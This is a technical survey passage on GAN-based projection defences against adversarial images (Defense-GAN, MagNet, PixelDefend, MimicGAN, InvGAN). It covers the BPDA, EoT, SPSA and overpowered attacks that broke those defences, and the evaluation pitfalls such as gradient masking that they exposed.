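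Defense-GAN's black-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was poor, between 37 and 59 percent for classifiers trained on reconstructions. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the size of the perturbation, which makes the clothes hard to recognise even for a person. In a separate test with another classifier, accuracy did fall as the perturbation grew, from 88.4 percent at $\epsilon = 0.1$ to 51.3 percent at 0.3. But perturbation size cannot explain why the same defence scored 87.9 percent against a white-box attack with the same $\epsilon$.

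That gap shows that the white-box tests did not make good use of what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge, train a substitute and carry out the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage as the black-box one. The results without a defence follow that order, but with Defense-GAN the black-box attacks do more damage on both datasets. The 98.8 percent is therefore at most an upper limit on how well the defence would do against a competent attacker. Samangouei and colleagues noted the same pattern in adversarial training, which tends to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones. They attribute it to *gradient masking*, in which the defence makes gradients uninformative without making the classifier much safer.

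Faces were harder to defend. On CelebA gender classification, Defense-GAN kept 91 to 93 percent accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 75 to 82 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On the same dataset and task, Ilyas and colleagues found that Invert-and-Classify lowered accuracy on clean faces from 97 to 84 percent.

### How long to search, and from how many starts

A longer search, which gets closer to the true projection, improved accuracy on clean digits, but under attack it helped only up to a point. With ten starts, accuracy on clean digits rose from 92.7 percent after 25 steps to 98.6 percent after 200 and 99.6 percent after 1,600. Under black-box FGSM, accuracy rose from 79.6 percent after 25 steps to 93.3 percent after 400, then fell to 90.8 percent after 1,600.

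Samangouei and colleagues explain the fall by noting that the search matches the altered image, since the clean one is unavailable. Early steps can greatly reduce the distance by getting the overall shape of the digit right. After that, part of the remaining mismatch is the perturbation itself, and the code starts to reproduce whatever parts of it the generator can produce. Stopping early therefore filters out some of the perturbation. This fits poorly with the theory, which concerns the closest image in the range, because on attacked digits the defence worked best when the search had not finished. The effect is modest, however, and Fashion-MNIST shows no clear peak, with accuracy under attack of 51.3 percent after 400 steps, 55.2 after 800 and 53.4 after 1,600.

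The number of starts mattered far more. With 100 steps and a single start, the defended classifier correctly labelled only 70.4 percent of clean digits and 53.3 percent of attacked ones. Twenty starts raised these figures to 99.7 and 94.6 percent. A search from one random code often ends in a poor local minimum, so the classifier receives an image that doesn't match the input.

On one graphics processor, projecting an image with 200 steps took about 0.68 seconds from ten starts and 0.54 seconds from one. The difference is small because the starts can run in parallel. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Samangouei and colleagues considered this speed acceptable for most applications, but these were greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and a car would need a faster method to read road signs.

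The Defense-GAN paper acknowledges two other difficulties. A defender who does not know the attack may struggle to choose the number of gradient descent steps, $L$, and random restarts, $R$, and a badly trained GAN makes the defence worse on both clean and attacked images. The second problem ruled out large, varied datasets. For ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the pretrained generator with a *deep image prior*, an untrained network whose weights the defender fits afresh to each image. Here too they had to stop early, before the network copied the noise. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 71 percent to between 35 and 50 percent.

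### Reconstruction error as an alarm

Since Defense-GAN computes the distance between the input and its reconstruction anyway, a defender can also use it to detect attacks. The rule is to raise an alarm when

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

This is the same as the rejection step of Invert-and-Classify. A low threshold $\theta$ catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Samangouei and colleagues measured this trade-off on every test image and a copy of it perturbed with FGSM. Detection worked well when the search was long and had many starting points, but when the perturbations were small, they could not catch attacks without many false alarms.

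The distances involved explain why. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves it by 8.4 in $L_2$ distance, or somewhat less if some pixels are already black or white. That is well above the representation error of about 2.0 for Bora and colleagues' digit model. Changing every pixel by one brightness level moves the digit by only 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from that error. Reconstruction error is therefore good at detecting attacks that a person would also notice. FGSM was also not designed to evade this kind of detection, which an attacker who knew about it would try to do.

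### MagNet, APE-GAN and PixelDefend

In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen cleaned images with autoencoders instead of searching a generator's range. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy an image by way of a simplified internal description. One autoencoder, the detector, rejects images that it copies badly, with a threshold set to reject at most 0.1 percent of clean digits. Another, the reformer, copies the remaining images and passes the copies to the classifier. On MNIST, MagNet handled more than 99 percent of attacked images correctly for nine of ten attacks. Meng and Chen counted a rejected attack as a success, so this figure is not comparable with Defense-GAN's. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence.

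The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time when it had access to MagNet's reformer. To counter this, MagNet used eight trained autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, which brought accuracy back to about 81 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. That figure mostly reflects how often the attacker guesses the wrong autoencoder. An attack on one autoencoder nearly always worked against that one but failed about 93 percent of the time against the others. The attacker guesses wrong seven times in eight, and seven eighths of 93 is about 81. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) appeared six months later.

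*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trained a generator to remove the perturbation from an image directly, rather than project the image onto the range of a pretrained GAN. The generator takes an image instead of a latent code, and it was trained on FGSM images paired with their clean originals. Its loss combined the squared error against the original with a term for fooling a discriminator. Because the generator receives the whole image, it does little harm to clean images. On ImageNet, the classifier's error on clean photographs rose only from 22.9 to 24.0 percent, while its error under FGSM fell from 72.9 to 40.1 percent. However, the defender has to know roughly what attack to expect. An APE-GAN trained on digits with $\epsilon = 0.3$ left an error of 2.8 percent at that strength, but 21.0 percent at 0.4. The attacks also targeted the classifier alone, without accounting for the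 generator.

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so assigns a probability to any image. PixelDefend goes through the image pixel by pixel and changes each value to the most probable one within a fixed distance, which was 16 brightness levels in the CIFAR-10 tests. The cleaned image therefore stays close to the input, whereas Defense-GAN may return an image of a different object. Against the strongest attack tested, with changes of up to 8 levels, PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0 to 46 percent. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 69 percent.

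In their measurements, adversarial images had much lower probability under the PixelCNN than clean ones, which supports the off-range hypothesis that attacks move images outside the region of natural images. But images with random noise also had low probability, and noise of the same strength left the undefended classifier 87 percent accurate, while a multi-step gradient attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Leaving the region of natural images is therefore not enough to fool a classifier. The direction of the change also matters, and a filter that only measures how unnatural an image looks does not capture it.

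### Why the inner loop was supposed to stop gradient attacks

An attacker can treat an autoencoder and the classifier behind it as one long network and compute gradients through both, as the white-box attack on MagNet did. The authors of both projection defences thought that a search would prevent this. Each step of the search updates the code by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \alpha \nabla_z \|G(z_t) - x\|_2^2$$

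where $\alpha$ is the step size. The input $x$ enters at every step, once directly and once through the code that the earlier steps produced. To find out how a pixel affects the label, an attacker has to differentiate the classifier, then the generator and then the whole loop:

$$\frac{dz_{t+1}}{dx} = (I - \alpha H_t)\frac{dz_t}{dx} - \alpha M_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to the code, and $M_t$ contains the mixed derivatives with respect to code and pixels. With 200 steps, the attacker has to chain 200 of these equations. Samangouei and colleagues argued that the computation becomes prohibitive as $L$ grows. Ilyas and colleagues tried to unroll their search, which took thousands of steps, but could not produce a working attack. Song and colleagues had similar trouble attacking PixelDefend. The gradients vanished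 during backpropagation, and ten hours of computing produced 100 images, none of which fooled the defended classifier.

As further evidence, Samangouei and colleagues noted that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM was 94.7 percent with 25 steps and 98.8 percent with 200, and they credited the longer loop with greater resistance. The improvement may have had nothing to do with gradients. A simpler explanation is that a longer search also reproduces clean digits better. In the tests without any attack, the same increase in steps raised another classifier's accuracy by almost six points.

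The argument also wrongly assumes that an attacker needs the exact gradient. Any direction that reliably raises the classifier's loss is enough, and an approximation that takes little compute can provide one. Within weeks of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that seven of nine defences from a single conference depended on gradients being hard to use, and that attackers could get around this.

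## The attacks that defeated GAN projection, 2018 to 2019

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend both put a long computation between the image and the classifier, and their designers could not get useful gradients through it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suspected that the classifiers behind it were still easy to fool. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on bad gradients, including PixelDefend, and partially defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN. By July 2019, Ilyas and colleagues had fully defeated Defense-GAN in a revised version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, now with Jalal as first author, and had turned their attack into a training method.

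### How a defence can block gradients and stay vulnerable

A defence has *obfuscated gradients* if its design keeps an attacker from finding a useful direction by ordinary differentiation. Athalye and colleagues found three causes:

- *Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
- *Stochastic* gradients change from run to run because the defence is random, so a single run can point the wrong way.
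- *Vanishing or exploding* gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control over a long chain of computations, such as the search in Defense-GAN.

None of these removes any adversarial images. Suppose a classifier's score for "gibbon" is ten times the brightness of one pixel, and a defence first rounds that brightness to the nearest tenth. At a brightness of 0.52, the gradient is zero because a tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0.5. At 0.56, the rounded value is 0.6 and the score is a full point higher. The attacker can't tell this from the gradient, even though the adversarial image differs by only 0.04 in brightness.

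Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) stress in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a model is safe only if no adversarial image exists within the permitted distance. One algorithm's failure to find such an image does not guarantee that none exists. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used the term *obscurity* for the accuracy under the attack that was run minus the accuracy under the best possible attack. Researchers usually cannot compute the second figure, but each stronger attack raises the lower bound on obscurity.

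Athalye and colleagues listed signs that something is wrong with a defense's test results, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step ones, random guessing finding adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss, or a larger permitted distortion not helping the attacker. Defense-GAN showed two other signs on the list. Black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones, and an attack with no limit on distortion often failed, though it should always succeed because it could simply replace a 4 with a 9. Samangouei and colleagues had run this unlimited attack, Carlini-Wagner, through the unrolled search, and it fooled their most vulnerable classifier only 30 percent of the time and their strongest less than 5 percent.

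### BPDA and EoT

BPDA keeps the troublesome step when computing the classifier's output and replaces it with something simpler when computing the gradient. If the cleaning step $g$ returns an image close to its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u) \big|_{u = g(x)}$$

In BPDA, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, applies that gradient to the uncleaned image, and repeats. In the rounding example, BPDA takes the slope of 10 at 0.5 and applies it at 0.52, which keeps pushing the brightness up until the rounded value jumps. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack may need more steps. The attacker still has to use the real cleaning step in the forward pass. Against PixelDefend, replacing it in both the forward and backward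 passes did not work at all.

EoT handles randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$, the attacker aims at the average output and uses the fact that

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

At each step, the attacker runs the defence several times and moves in the direction of the average gradient. Ten runs per step were enough to reduce accuracy to zero against one defence that randomly switched off parts of the network.

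Athalye and colleagues proposed a third technique, *reparameterisation*, for long searches. The attacker optimises a latent code $z$ instead of the pixels and submits $G(z)$. If projection leaves this image unchanged, the attacker does not need to differentiate through the search.

### PixelDefend falls twice

Using BPDA alone, Athalye and colleagues cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 percent with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Song and colleagues had measured 46 percent. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

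Uesato and colleagues reached almost the same figure without using gradients at all. Their attack, SPSA, picks a random vector $v$ whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$, tries the image a little way in both directions, and estimates the slope from the difference:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(x + \delta v) - f(x - \delta v)}{2\delta} \, v$$

It averages many such estimates and takes a step. Since SPSA only needs outputs, vanishing gradients are no obstacle. It brought PixelDefend down to 10 percent, whereas the strongest of the original attacks had left 75 percent in their replication. (They used a faster, gradient-based variant of PixelDefend, so the figures may not carry over exactly.)

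Uesato and colleagues also tested the off-range hypothesis more directly. Song and colleagues had observed that a PixelCNN assigns low probabilities to adversarial images, which suggests using the probability to detect them. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of clean images, this detector caught 99.7 percent of ordinary PGD images. Uesato and colleagues then added the PixelCNN's probability to the attacker's objective. The detector caught none of the new images, and the PixelCNN assigned them higher probabilities than the originals. An attacker who accounted for the PixelCNN could therefore avoid the low probabilities that Song and colleagues had observed.

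### Adversarial images inside the generator's range

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if projection worked perfectly. They looked for an image in the generator's range that is close to the original digit $x$ and gets the wrong label:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that rewards misclassification, weighted by $c$. The search starts from the code whose image is closest to $x$ and runs for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per digit. Each step differentiates through the generator only once, so the gradients neither vanish nor explode.

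The attack succeeded on every digit with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the same classifier without a defence. These numbers are $L_2$ sizes divided by 784, the number of pixels, so the ordinary $L_2$ sizes are about 2.1 and 1.45. Perfect projection would therefore force an attacker to change the digit by slightly less than 50% more, and would give no other protection.

Even that increase may be partly unrelated to robustness. The adversarial image has to be in the generator's range and the original digit is not, so the distance between them is at least the representation error. That error was about 2.0 for Bora and colleagues' digit generator, which is a different model.

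The result shows that the generator can produce adversarial images close to real digits. This refutes the strong form of the off-range hypothesis, that the generator cannot produce adversarial images. A perfect projector would pass these images to the classifier unchanged.

### Why the same images failed against Defense-GAN

When Athalye and colleagues gave these images to the actual Defense-GAN, the attack failed. The imperfect projector was harder to fool than a perfect one because its gradient descent changes even images that are already in the generator's range. It stops at a nearby latent code or in a different local minimum, so the classifier receives a different image from the one the attacker prepared.

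The toy generator with the L-shaped range shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker submits (2, 0), which is in the range and has the code 2. A search that starts from a negative code approaches zero without crossing it, so its output approaches (0, 0), a distance of 2 from an image the generator could have matched exactly.

An attack that minimises distortion tends to stop just across the classifier's decision boundary, so a slight change in the code can put the digit back on the correct side. That may also reconcile the failure with Lipton and Tripathi's result that gradient descent recovers nearly all the codes of a DCGAN's own images. They tested randomly drawn codes and measured how close the search came, but a code close to an attacker's can still produce an image that is classified correctly.

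### The BPDA attack and its 55 percent

Against the real system, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a penalty on $L_2$ distortion, and treated the whole search as if it returned its input. This reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55 percent, with a maximum distortion of 0.0051 among the successful attacks. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports that Defense-GAN kept 85.2 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under PGD but only 26.6 percent under BPDA.

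Defense-GAN may protect fewer than 55 percent of digits, because BPDA works best when cleaning changes an image little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression but loses most of its effect against diffusion models, which clean an image by adding noise and removing it in many steps, and so alter even clean images a lot. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one BPDA attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69 percent, compared with 68 percent on clean images. GAN projection also changes clean images a good deal, so the identity function approximates it poorly.

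Later work showed that BPDA can greatly overestimate a defense's robustness. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a purifier that refines an image in 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy was 49.8 percent under BPDA combined with EoT, but only 6.1 percent under an attack that used exact gradients through all the steps. Exact gradients had seemed impractical because the computer had to store every intermediate result, and Samangouei and colleagues had counted on even a 200-step loop being prohibitive. Du and colleagues save only the image after each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which keeps graphics memory constant but roughly doubles the running time.

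Attacks now use BPDA for particular steps of a defense. The attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) passes exact gradients through every denoising step of several purifiers, averages over their noise and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Even then, an evaluator can rarely be sure that an attack has reached its limit. Running this one for longer cut the accuracy of one purifier by another 15 points.

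### Whether an accident counts as security

After the BPDA attack, Defense-GAN's principle had failed completely, but its implementation still resisted attackers who knew everything about it. Carlini (2018) listed it in a conference talk as a challenge for others, remarking that the group had broken it "only partially".

This arguably counts as protection, since the threat model already gives the attacker the generator, the classifier and the code, so nothing was hidden. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) went further and called obfuscated gradients necessary but not sufficient for any defence, arguing that an attacker can easily overcome anything that allows direct gradient calculation.

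Adversarial training is a counterexample to that last claim. It leaves gradients intact, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the 47 percent that its designers reported on CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues tested whether gradient-based attacks were missing weaknesses in it and found almost none. For only 0.2 percent of images, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed.

Athalye and colleagues also reject difficulty as a measure of robustness. They regard two defences with the same weaknesses as equally robust, even if one takes ten times as long to attack. This is a little too strict for practice, where an attacker may have a deadline, but a defender who relies on slow attacks needs to know how slow they will stay. Nobody could estimate that for Defense-GAN, because its resistance came from search errors that nobody had designed or measured. A better optimiser, which any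 engineer would want for clean images, would have removed some of these errors and brought the defence closer to the perfect projector, which fails every time.

The accident delayed attackers, perhaps by a year and a half. To get past it, an attacker had to find images in the generator's range that stay adversarial when the search moves them.

### Deriving the overpowered attack

Ilyas and colleagues began with a more general question: how badly can any projection defence fail? Take their own Invert-and-Classify, which rejects an image if the search finds nothing within a distance $\eta$ of it. Let $x$ be a real image that passes this test and $x'$ an altered copy, at most $\varepsilon$ away, that also passes. The search returns $G(z)$ for $x$ and $G(z')$ for $x'$. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two outputs is at most the length of the detour through $x$ and $x'$:

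$$\|G(z) - G(z')\| \le \underbrace{\|G(z) - x\|}_{\le\, \eta} + \underbrace{\|x - x'\|}_{\le\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|x' - G(z')\|}_{\le\, \eta} \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

So every successful attack on the defence leaves behind a pair of codes whose images are at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart and get different labels. The *overpowered attack* looks for such pairs directly:

$$\max_{z, z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)), C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\| \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

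where $C$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much its two answers differ. The attack is overpowered because it chooses both images, and neither has to be near a real one. In effect, the attacker also decides where the search ends up. That takes care of the accident that protected Defense-GAN, since the bound holds however badly the search performs, as long as it returns something within $\eta$.

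If the true maximum were small, the defence would be safe against every permitted attack. Gradient methods can show that a bad pair exists, but they can't prove that the maximum is small, because they may miss the worst pair.

This generality makes the bound loose. If the representation error is 2.0 and the attacker changes the input by 1.5, the two images may be as much as 5.5 apart. Some pairs of images that far apart show different digits, which the classifier should label differently.

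The attack produced many pairs of faces that looked alike but got different gender labels, sometimes with slight differences in facial hair or the eyes. Ilyas and colleagues report that it reduced the accuracy of Invert-and-Classify to 0 percent, but that none of these images changed the label when run through the complete system, including the search. The 0 percent therefore seems to apply to a perfect projector, as did Athalye and colleagues' first attack.

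### From 55 percent to 3

To defeat the real Defense-GAN on real digits, Ilyas and colleagues gave up the freedom to choose both images. They fixed the test digit $x$, with correct label $y$, and looked for one code:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \left[ \mathcal{L}\left( C\left( G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2} \right), y \right) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

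The loss is now the Carlini-Wagner loss, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The formula also includes a new random vector $\tau$, rescaled to length $\sigma$, which represents the error the search will make. The attacker uses EoT, averaging over 100 such vectors at each step, and so finds an image whose neighbours are misclassified too. If the search then returns a neighbouring image instead of the exact one, the label is probably still wrong.

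With $\sigma = 0.5$, the attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits to 3 percent when the defence used Athalye and colleagues' settings of 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts. With Samangouei and colleagues' original settings of 200 steps and ten starts, accuracy fell to 5 percent, but the attacker had to try values of $\sigma$ from 1 to 3.5 on each digit, apparently because the shorter search varied much more. Defense-GAN had kept 55 percent accuracy under BPDA, and at least 52 of those points came from BPDA's failure to find adversarial examples rather than from robustness.

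The distortion limit of 0.0051 per pixel is larger than it sounds, since it corresponds to an ordinary $L_2$ norm of about 4.0. That is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 by about 36 of 255 brightness levels. It is nearly three times the distortion needed on average to fool the undefended classifier, although the FGSM tests that Defense-GAN had passed allowed up to 8.4. Ilyas and colleagues took the limit from the BPDA attack to make the results comparable, and imposed it on every digit.

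Morlock and Wang (2020) objected in *MAD-VAE* that a latent-space attack with such a large distance limit can change which digit the image shows. They show an altered image, at an $L_2$ distance of 3.82 and so within the limit, that looks like a digit of another class. If a 4 has become a 9, a classifier that labels it "9" is correct. This problem is worse for attacks inside the generator's range than for ordinary noise, because the generator turns every code into something digit-like. Neither paper reports how often this happens, so the true accuracy of Defense-GAN under this attack could be somewhat above 3 percent.

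The measured accuracy also depends on how successes are counted. Trying several values of $\sigma$ gives the attacker several chances per digit, and one success is enough. Morlock and Wang ran the attack on Defense-VAE, which replaces the search with an encoder trained to turn attacked images into clean ones. Its accuracy was 33.5 percent if a digit had to be classified correctly at every value of $\sigma$, and 44.4 percent over all the attacked images together. The counting method affects the 5 percent result but not the 3 percent one, for which Ilyas and colleagues used a single value.

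These objections cast doubt on the exact figures, but the defence still fails. The attack on a perfect projector needed a mean distortion of only 2.1, about half the limit, and BPDA had already caused almost half of the digits to be misclassified using a crude approximation.

### The Robust Manifold Defense

An attack that finds new kinds of mistakes can also supply training examples. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues looks for harmful changes around each training image. Ilyas and colleagues proposed adding pairs from the overpowered attack, which come from the generator and don't depend on any particular training image:

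$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{\|G(z) - G(z')\| \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(C_\theta(G(z)), C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1 - \mu) \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, C_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attack on the classifier with its current parameters $\theta$. The second term is the ordinary loss on $N$ training images, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The limit is now $2\eta + 2\varepsilon$ because no step rejects altered images that are too far from the range. If $x$ is within $\eta$ of the range, a copy that is $\varepsilon$ away from $x$ is within $\eta + \varepsilon$ of the range, and the triangle inequality gives a limit of $\eta + \varepsilon + (\eta + \varepsilon)$.

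They argued that this makes the inner search easier, since it runs over a few dozen or a few hundred latent variables instead of all the pixels. If the classifier's outputs are similar for every such pair, there should be no adversarial images near real ones either.

The MNIST experiment used a simpler recipe:

1. Train a classifier with Mądry and colleagues' method, against PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 1.5.
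2. Use the overpowered attack to find 50 pairs, and take one gradient step that makes the classifier's answers to each pair more alike.
3. Resume ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about ten times.

The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN. The table gives MNIST test accuracy in percent under 40-step white-box PGD. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, held the previous record.

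| Training method | $L_2$ limit 1.5 | $L_2$ limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.93 | 76.09 |
| TRADES | 91.88 | 69.59 |
| Robust Manifold Defense | 96.26 | 95.21 |

The overpowered attack had a surprisingly large effect given that it contributed only about ten gradient steps in total, spread among some fifty passes of ordinary adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the classifier out of a local minimum and that training then finds a better one. They do not report the obvious control, which would be to push the weights by the same amount in a random direction. Using the pairs more often made the results worse, because the classifier began to fit flaws in the generated images and could fall to chance accuracy.

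### What the method needs from its generator

The argument requires a small $\eta$, so the generator must come close to every real image. With a poor generator, the permitted distance between the paired images grows until the classifier has to treat different digits as the same. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the classifier overly defensive, and they call the need for a good generator the main limitation of their method.

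Their experiment on faces shows how hard the condition is to meet. They set the squared limit to about 2.46, an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value. Bora and colleagues' face generator had an average squared error of 0.020 on real faces, a hundred times as much. The two teams used different GANs and perhaps different pixel scales, but the gap is so wide that the limit was probably far too tight for the triangle inequality to apply. With projection in front of the classifier, the training still raised accuracy from 84 to 90 percent on clean faces and from 62 to 75 percent under the strongest PGD test. These gains are useful evidence for the recipe, though the theoretical argument cannot explain them.

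### Doubts about the 96 percent

The MNIST table shows one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. When the limit rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the other two classifiers lose about 14 and 22 points, while the Robust Manifold Defense loses one. Either the classifier is remarkably robust or PGD has trouble attacking it. The table includes no other kind of attack. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 gave nearly the same figures, which rules out only a shortage of steps.

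Later work on MNIST gives reason to suspect that PGD overestimates robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared attacks on three MNIST classifiers at five $L_2$ limits. In the worst case, even a much more thorough version of PGD left accuracy 50.4 percentage points higher than the best attack did. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that some adversarially trained MNIST classifiers resisted gradient attacks reasonably well but were vulnerable to gradient-free ones.

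*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) explained one such case. Mądry and colleagues' best-known MNIST classifier, trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, had learned first-layer filters that set faint pixel values to zero. These filters block faint changes to black pixels, but they also remove the gradients that an $L_2$ attacker would follow. The Robust Manifold Defense started from a classifier trained against $L_2$ changes, which may not have learned such filters. Gradient-free attacks could have tested whether it had. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) had already set a higher standard by combining gradient attacks with attacks that use only scores or labels, attacks transferred from other models, and one designed specifically for the defence.

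Projection defences are hard to evaluate because real images are never quite in the GAN's range, so a test cannot easily separate representation error from robustness. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) avoided this problem by building a version of ImageNet made entirely of images a GAN can produce, and then trained classifiers against changes to both pixels and latent codes. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer praised the idea as a way to evaluate such defences but did not believe that the proposed defence worked.

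## Improved GAN inversion and what it keeps or loses, 2019 to 2026

The attacks on Defense-GAN showed that a generator can produce adversarial images. Even without an attacker, projection's search often returns an image missing details that the classifier relies on. Between 2019 and 2022, three teams tried to improve projection by changing this search. They recovered some of the lost detail but did much less to stop attackers who accounted for the generator.

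### MimicGAN: modelling the corruption

Plain projection compares the generated image with the input pixel by pixel. If someone has rotated a photograph of a face, the search looks for an upright face that matches a tilted one, and does badly. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2019), in *MimicGAN*, added a small *surrogate* network $\hat f$ that imitates whatever happened to the images. They fitted it together with the latent codes:

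$$\min_{\theta, \, z_1, \dots, z_N} \; \sum_{j=1}^N \|y_j - \hat f_\theta(G(z_j))\|_1$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the corrupted images and $\theta$ contains the surrogate's weights. A small extra term favours images that the GAN's discriminator classifies as real. The method keeps the generator fixed and alternates between adjusting the surrogate and adjusting the codes. It then discards the surrogate and returns $G(z_j)$ as the cleaned image.

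Each image has its own code, but all the images share one surrogate. A single dark photograph could show a bright face that someone darkened or a face in poor light, and it is impossible to tell which from the picture alone. If several photographs are dark, a common cause is more likely. On rotated faces, the surrogate overfitted with one image, while eight to ten images gave about the same error as 100.

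MimicGAN works well when all the images share the same corruption. Anirudh and colleagues took a simple classifier trained on MNIST and tested it on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 71.3 percent with no cleaning. Plain projection lowered that to 58.2 percent, while MimicGAN raised it to 80.8 percent.

Adversarial perturbations fit this scheme less well, because an attacker usually computes a new one for each image. Anirudh and colleagues suggest that the surrogate learns an average perturbation. They tested MimicGAN on 500 Fashion-MNIST images, cleaned in batches of 100, with a classifier that scored 91.5 percent on clean images. A PGD attack on the classifier alone reduced its accuracy to 5.4 percent. Defense-GAN raised it to 69.9 percent and MimicGAN to 75.7 percent.

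When the attack also accounted for the GAN, Defense-GAN scored 27.3 percent and MimicGAN 31.1 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for the undefended classifier on the same images. MimicGAN's lead of about four points is no larger than the reported spread of its results. The attack was not fully adaptive because it did not account for the surrogate, and Anirudh and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the surrogate may break it easily. The batches also contained only attacked images, and a single attacked image among clean ones would give the surrogate little to learn from.

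### InvGAN: a better starting point

Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, kept Defense-GAN's search but replaced its random starts. Their method, InvGAN, trains an *inverter* network $I$ that looks at an image and guesses its code. The training needs no photographs, only the generator. It draws a code $z$, generates $G(z)$, and passes the image through the inverter and the generator again. Three losses then correct the inverter:

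- The *code loss*, $\|z - I(G(z))\|$, penalises a wrong code.
- The *image loss*, $\max(\|G(z) - G(I(G(z)))\|, \eta)$, penalises a wrong picture, but only down to a tolerance $\eta$. Below that, the inverter gains nothing by blurring the picture to shave off a little more pixel error.
- The *adversarial loss* comes from a new discriminator that tries to tell $G(z)$ from the regenerated copy.

For an incoming image, gradient descent starts from the inverter's estimate and runs for 1,000 steps in the defence tests. It uses no restarts, which saves much of the time.

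On CIFAR-10, gradient descent without the inverter reached an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for InvGAN with 200 steps. But a classifier correctly labelled 59 percent of InvGAN's reconstructions and 44 percent of the others. Projection searches for the image closest in pixels, which apparently is not always the one that best preserves the label.

Lin and colleagues did attack the whole system. Under BPDA, InvGAN kept 87 percent accuracy on MNIST and 71 percent on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 79 and 59 percent for Defense-GAN. But Athalye and colleagues had already used BPDA to reduce Defense-GAN to 55 percent on MNIST, so Lin's version of the attack was probably weaker. Another attack, which used the inverter as a differentiable stand-in for the search, reduced InvGAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 49 percent. Plain FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$, aimed at the classifier alone,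 reduced it to 28 percent. An attack on the classifier alone should not be more effective than attacks designed for the defence, unless their size limits differ.

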